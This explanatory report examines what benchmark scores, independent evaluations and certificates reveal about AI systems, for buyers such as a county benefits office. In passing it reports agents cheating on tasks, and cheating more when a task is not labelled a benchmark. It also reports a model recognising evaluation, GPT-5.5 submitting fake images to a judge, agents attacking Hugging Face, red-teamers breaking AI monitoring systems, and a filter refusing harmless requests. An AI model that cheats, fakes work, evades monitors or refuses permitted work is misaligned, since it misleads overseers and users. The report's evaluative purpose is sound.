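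All five models are now out of date, and the study provides little evidence on whether the gap has closed. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that led the field at their release. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate hardly moved, but the kinds of failure changed. On many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and fell short only on code quality.

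A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, scores solutions partly on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what would make them refuse a change. A solution that fails any of these blocking criteria gets zero, while the rest get a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability.

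Some of the checks have no equivalent in SWE-bench Verified. One runs the model's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Another limits which files the model may change. In one task, the model had to send every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of long warnings through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The maintainer's criteria ruled this out because, although the result looks the same on screen today, the message would be split between two places if somebody later changed where the function sends its output.

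The second version came out in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether a model that is told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. The leading models' scores fell, though not equally:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in percentage points | Score on version 2.0 |
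|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |

The tasks also got bigger, so the falls do not measure a gap between testing and use. But models within 11 points of each other on the old version are up to 28 points apart on the new one, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. A buyer relying on the old scores would have thought the choice of model mattered much less than it does. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison.

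FrontierCode is still a test, because no maintainer decides whether to merge each answer. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and language models apply them. The results show that current models often miss a maintainer's standard on difficult tasks, but not how often they would miss it on the ordinary issues in METR's study.

### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work beyond programming and uses human judges. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and accompanying files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning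 that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the same companies' models were by then scoring very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those scores were a poor guide to how well the models could do paid work. Automation rates soon rose. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported July results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

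So the best result rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Scores on real work can evidently rise as fast as scores on exam-style benchmarks, and a year-old measurement of the gap is a poor guide to the gap today. At 41.3%, well over half of the projects still fall below a paying client's standard.

Some of the rise came from the software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July agents ran in a stronger set-up than the 2025 ones. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes one addition, a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. 凤凰网科技 reports that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other two models $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Fable 5's lead in July therefore applies to the whole set-up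 at that budget, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model itself.

The index also leaves out some of what freelancers do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people. No agent had to get a clear brief from a client or adapt when the client changed their mind halfway through.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, came closer to ordinary employment by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of marking criteria. Work that meets two-thirds of the criteria can still be useless to the person who asked for it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong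 (2026) then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. These are current models, so the gap remains, although one organisation's tasks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

### When patients and doctors use the answers

In these software and freelance tests, the AI system does the whole job, but in other uses a person often has to ask the question, understand the reply and act on it. Andrew Bean, who also led *Measuring what Matters*, and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this interaction in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

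Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

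When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, both no better than the control group.

The conversations show why participants did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. Participants often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside others, and participants failed to pick it out. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results did not predict how real participants would fare.

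All three models date from 2024, so the 34.5% figure may not apply to current assistants. Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice. But giving the models more medical knowledge would have done little to help these participants name a condition, because the models could already do that nearly every time on their own.

Trained users can also get little benefit from a model that scores well on its own. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

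A later study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), had a better result. It examined 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them when it detected a likely mistake. Doctors who later rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. However, patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

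The Nairobi tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that had failed to help the public in the Oxford study. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the model's knowledge can hardly explain the difference in results. The Nairobi users were clinicians, and they didn't have to think of questions because the tool raised problems itself. Similarly, if claimants will type their own questions into the benefits office's assistant, testing it with well-formed questions from staff is a poor way to predict the answers claimants will get.

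### Telling the causes apart

A gap between a score and real use can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. Contamination, which occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data, is the easiest for a buyer to avoid. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent this, and the Remote Labor Index has 230 private projects and 10 public ones. The county could write its own questions about local rules and keep them off the internet.

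Narrow grading is harder to get rid of, because a good grader needs much of the skill that the job requires. 凤凰网科技 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human judges with AI ones, the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. An automated grader may therefore be good enough for choosing between two products but badly wrong about whether either can do the job.

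Missing context is a different problem, because it can arise even when the test itself is sound. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of made-up answers. The same weakness that might lead a model to invent a historical fact in a general test might lead it to invent a refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. A model with a high score can still fail once a company connects it to its own documents, filters and tools. Older kinds of AI have this problem too. Hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool, performed worse outside the company than its maker had reported. Better models may narrow the gap by inferring more for themselves, but they can't infer a local rule that nobody has given them, which is one reason to run local pilots.

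How people use a system's output needs to be measured separately, with the people who will really use the system. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Those models have long been superseded, so the finding shouldn't be used to estimate how AI affects programmers' speed now, but it does show that a tool can solve many problems alone and still slow down the people who use it. Evaluation awareness can create a further gap between test results and real use, even when the questions, grading and users are all realistic.

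Finally, the product may change after the test. Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 with a new safety filter, which passes suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version scored 54.8% on the APEX-SWE software test, about 10 points below the model's June score. The filter was catching harmless programming requests. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed, so a software company may have been more likely than a law firm to notice the difference.

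Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal when a request triggered the filter, unless they had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others counted the refusals and substitutions. Scores that include them are closer to what a buyer will get, provided that the buyer's software handles refusals the same way as the evaluator's.

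## What does an independent evaluator add?

Independence removes the doubt that whoever produced a result wanted it to come out well. It doesn't make the test relevant or the sample large enough, and independent evaluators can still get different results. The evaluators who scored the re-released Claude Fable 5 disagreed about how to count its refusals, so their results differed even where nobody had a reason to favour Anthropic.

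An independent evaluator can assess a developer's claim that a system is safe by rerunning the developer's tests, running different tests, or checking whether the results support the claim. "Independently evaluated" can mean any of these, so a buyer has to ask which one was done.

### Rerunning tests, running new ones and checking the reasoning

Rerunning a test guards mainly against misreporting. In the benefits case, 520 clean prompts cut the odds that the assistant is unsafe nearly 14-fold when the county compares a harm rate of 1 in 100 with one of 1 in 200. That calculation takes the vendor's report on trust. Suppose instead that there is a probability q that the vendor would leave any failures out. For an assistant with harm rate p, the probability of a clean report is then:

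q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^520

If q is one in ten, an unsafe assistant gets a clean report 10.5% of the time and an acceptable one gets it 16.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.63, so a clean report cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of only 1.6. Even this small suspicion of the vendor removes most of the test's value. If a laboratory with no reason to hide failures runs the same prompts and finds none, the county can use that result instead and regain the 14-fold reduction.

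A rerun repeats all the original test's faults, though. If the prompts leave out backdated payments, the laboratory's rerun leaves them out too. Reruns can also be hard to arrange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. She also pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

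An independent evaluator's new tests can find faults that the developer did not think to look for. METR lists two such exercises from 2026. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and had also succeeded. A vulnerability that others can reproduce is real even if a small team found it, but failing to find any in three weeks would have shown much less about whether the systems were secure.

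An evaluator may be able to check a developer's reasoning without running a model, but only if the developer has written its argument down. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer can accept some of these claims and reject others, which is more informative than a single verdict on the model.

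### The survey of 16 staff

METR's review of an earlier edition shows how much this kind of check can find. In that February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

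METR concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this one. The sample size alone is a serious limitation, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

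Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, which mattered because the survey sample was only 16. METR also found that Anthropic's argument covered what would happen if a model fully automated research, but left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then.

Despite all this, METR agreed with the conclusion, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. By May, METR's own evaluations of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. The support for Anthropic's claim therefore came largely from outside its report, and some of it existed only because three months had passed without incident.

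METR's review added more than its agreement. The survey's weakness matters more for the next model than it did for Opus 4.6, because a company that asks its staff the same questions about a more capable model will not yet have months of uneventful use as additional evidence. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options and other sources of evidence that might give earlier warning.

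METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It had done the same in March for a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, covering drafts dated 11 February and 3 March. Outside review can improve a developer's document as well as grade it. A quotation from a review therefore needs a date, because the developer may since have fixed the fault it describes.

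### What METR learned from private evidence

By autumn METR had access to much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. That comes to about half a year of one person's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included figures on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

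METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

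Private access affected the result in at least two ways. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of unreleased models rule out an argument that could be made from released models alone, that progress had jumped once but was otherwise no faster than before. Private access also gave a fuller picture of Anthropic's August report, whose public version described the research speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

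The public wording was accurate, but it had a problem that only someone able to compare the two documents could see. Rerunning a benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a capability level Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of growing danger. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. METR's disagreement with Anthropic had also shifted since May, from whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion to whether the company had already reached its own threshold.

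Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, reasoning that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about them.

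The public therefore has METR's judgement but only part of the basis for it. That judgement is still valuable, since METR criticised Anthropic in both reviews and seems to have had no financial reason to reach either conclusion. But its weight, unlike that of a published dataset, depends on how far the reader trusts METR. It also loses detail when others report it. AP (2026) led its story with Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the lead omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

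### Who can withhold what

Outside evaluators worked with AI companies on widely varying terms, even within the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state their terms at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

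A company's power to veto a review makes the review weaker evidence, even if the company doesn't use it. If companies can block reviews they dislike, the published ones will be disproportionately favourable, and readers can't tell how many were blocked. Here the reviewers disclosed the veto, so readers can at least take it into account.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the two documents of 5 November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

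Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more generous arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks.

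Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into each category. Model design could be a broad category, so the first reports will be a better guide than the announcement to how strict the terms are.

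In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviours such as deception. It gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

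| Engagement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep from the public | What the evaluators can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review, or any part of it | That Anthropic held these rights and redacted nothing |
| METR's documents of 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
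| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Information that Anthropic places in categories fixed beforehand | Whether they think a redaction was justified |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

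The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the restriction most likely to matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Apollo traces to a much earlier stage of development than the finished version that outsiders usually test. Testing the finished version therefore could not have caught it. If Transluce finds something similar in an internal-only model, the full account will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will have to wait for it.

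Critics have focused on whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who believes that only two of the four organisations can talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

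Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but does not accept that it fulfils Altman's promise. The published terms make his view hard to dispute. The pilot may still produce good work on the questions it covers, and readers can see from the terms which questions those are. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement.

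### Grading the audit and grading the system

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing arrangements like these in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company says.
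- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. It also covers risks from the company as a whole, not only from its systems.
- **AAL-3** drops the assumption that the company is honest. The auditor needs enough access to rule out deception on any important point.
- **AAL-4** makes that verification continuous, so that it would still work against a company that was actively trying to deceive the auditor.

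The proposal treats AAL-1 as a starting point for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Nobody yet has the technical means or the organisations to carry out the upper two levels. By these descriptions, Transluce's pilot would be at about AAL-1. METR's autumn work used interviews and internal data, which moves it towards AAL-2, but it examined one question rather than the whole company. Neither could have ruled out deliberate deception, because in both cases the company controlled what the evaluators saw.

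An AAL rates the audit rather than the company being audited. A badly run developer could undergo a thorough AAL-2 audit and get a damning report, so buyers learn very little from a vendor that advertises its level without the findings.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, another proposal from January 2026, rates the system instead. Assessors interview the people who commission, build, run and use it, then rate on a four-point scale how closely the work follows good practice. The researchers tried their prototype on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The housing tool is much closer to the county's problem than anything METR does. Two trials are an early test. Averaging the ratings would also let tidy documentation make up for a failure to check whether the right people get housed.

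### An outsider's score is still a test score

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results from its own safety tests. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and found large differences between models:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
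| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A common test run by an outside evaluator is a clear improvement on five developers each choosing their own test. The developers no longer control which results appear, and the models are compared on the same scenarios.

These scores also share the other limits of test scores. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost exactly Fable 5.2's result. More runs would not solve this, because runs of the same scenario resemble one another. If the correlation between runs within a scenario is ρ, then by a formula from survey statistics, even an unlimited number of runs provides no more information than 25/ρ independent runs, or 50 if ρ is 0.5. The gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.2 is far too large to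 be due to chance, but one or two scenarios could account for the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

In an experiment by peralice, another outside evaluator, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when nothing labelled the task a benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the 25-scenario test. The tasks were different, so both results could be right. But a buyer who quotes 4.1% as Fable 5.2's general cheating rate is overgeneralizing from those 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate needs similar care, because that model shows signs of recognizing when it is being evaluated.

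The county would learn little from the tracker about its own assistant, because a model that never cheats can still give a claimant the wrong deadline.

### Short visits, old versions and few evaluators

Most outside engagements are brief. METR's attacks on monitoring systems took three weeks each, Transluce's pilot will take six weeks, and Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. An outside evaluator can find faults in that time but can rarely show that none remain. Apollo's work will cover four questions about whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. It will give the public no information about other matters, such as how well OpenAI protects its customers' data.

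Results also go out of date. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, and Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 that same month, November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, and came out in May. The four companies had no right to approve the report, which made it freer than some later reviews, but METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The delay is not only the evaluators' fault, because negotiating redactions and reading the evidence properly take time. Embedding evaluators in a company could shorten it, which is one of the better arguments for doing so.

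Very few people can do this work. METR is Anthropic's main embedded evaluator and one of OpenAI's four, and it also produced the four-company report. It does not seem to be short of money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims, and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Many people with that expertise presumably gained it at AI companies, which often pay staff partly in shares.

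Independence is harder to keep when the pool of evaluators is small. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies in these engagements, which avoids the problem found in experiments on who pays the auditor, but they still need the company's permission to come back. Apollo Research has previously worked with OpenAI to test its methods for preventing scheming, so it knows the subject unusually well but may end up assessing techniques it helped refine. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which suggests the company also sees the risk.

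Wider access also creates a security problem, because evaluators who hold a company's secrets become targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably cite such incidents when it limits access, but a developer with something to hide could use the same argument.

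None of these organisations is likely to visit a county benefits office. But the vendor's file contains an outside evaluation, and the county can ask who chose the tests, what the evaluator could not see and whether the vendor could have blocked the report. That evaluation covered the previous version, so the easiest useful request is for the same evaluator to repeat the tests on the version now for sale.

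## What does a certificate certify?

The vendor in the benefits case holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system. A certifier issued it after deciding that the way the vendor runs its AI work met that standard. The vendor itself hired the certifier, proposed the scope and decided which of the standard's controls it needed. Other schemes divide these choices differently, and the European Union's AI Act will let many companies do the whole assessment themselves.

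### From the standard to the expiry date

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities and keep reviewing how well these arrangements work. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its choices, with reasons for any omissions, in a statement of applicability. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and follow different controls.

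The vendor then proposes a scope, which is the part of its business that the certifier will examine, and hires a certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of management systems and bars them from consulting on the systems they certify. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers that audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need, how to calculate audit length, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. IEC (2025) describes these requirements as additions to the general rules, so a certifier has to meet both. According to ISO, AI needs its own rules because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency.

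Certifiers are also checked. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profits, explains that a certifier will typically need accreditation from a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The American equivalent, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own the following May. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers, came out ten months after ANAB's first accreditation, so the earliest accredited certificates are older than those rules. A buyer shown one of these certificates can ask whether the certifier has since met the newer standard.

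In the first stage of the audit, auditors read the vendor's policies. In the second, they interview staff and look at records to see whether the vendor follows them. They can only look at a sample. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a manager to approve every software change, but 20 of the 400 changes it made in a year had no approval. Auditors who check 25 changes at random have a better than one in four chance of finding nothing wrong. A clean audit, like a clean set of test prompts, limits how common a fault is likely to be but doesn't rule it out.

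Someone who was not on the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. The vendor must correct any serious failure before that decision, but for a minor one it needs only a plan to correct it. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. It can also make extra visits after a complaint or a major change, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

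### How to read the scope line

Suppose the vendor's certificate contains this line: "AI management system for the design and support of document-search software at the head office, statement of applicability version 3." The county can check each part of the line.

| Words on the certificate | What they cover | What the county should ask |
|---|---|---|
| "AI management system" | Policies, risk assessments, records and reviews | Who has tested the assistant's answers? |
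| "design and support" | Building the product and helping customers with it | Who runs the assistant once it is live? |
| "document-search software" | One product line | Is the benefits assistant part of it? |
| "at the head office" | Staff and records at one site | Where do the assistant's developers work? |
| "statement of applicability version 3" | The controls that the vendor selected | Which controls did it leave out, and why? |

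If the assistant is a separate product, this certificate doesn't cover its answers or the process that produced it. The county should also look for an accreditation body's mark and check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm may be accredited only for information security.

Large developers' certificates need to be read the same way. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have all announced that they hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Amazon's first announcement, in November 2024, listed four services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe), so it gave customers no evidence about Amazon's other AI services. A certificate also doesn't extend to other companies' products built on the certified company's work. If the benefits vendor builds its assistant on Claude, Anthropic's certificate covers how Anthropic manages its own work, but not anything the vendor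 has added.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company meets each of the standard's requirements, such as having and following a procedure for testing its AI systems, but doesn't test the model's behaviour. There is no pass mark for the system's answers, so a company could test thoroughly, get poor results, record them properly and still conform. The certificate remains valid when the company updates its model, and an auditor may not look at how the company handled the update until the next annual visit.

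### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, databases and payment software. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), owns the scheme. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). In November 2026, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it was the first business with a platform of its kind to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

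The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, sets them out in full and gives an example of how the requirements, audit and testing fit together. In the example, the risk is that an agent issues a refund without authority. The company must restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the size or frequency of its transactions and keep a record of every tool it uses. An auditor checks the settings and records to confirm that the limits exist. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, to see whether the limits hold under attack.

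Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess companies against the standard. The company seeking certification and its assessors first decide which agents to examine. AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the company fill them and tests the agents. The outside auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

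Certification under AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, includes tests of the system's behaviour. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks specific to the customer, made-up information and misuse of tools. A benefits assistant that invents a deadline could fail one of these tests, but only if the testers know enough about benefits to notice the error.

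However, none of the requirements sets a minimum score. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, describes results as pass and fail rates for each category of risk. Without those rates, a buyer can't tell whether a certified agent resisted 80% of attacks or 99%, so the county would need to see the test report as well as the certificate.

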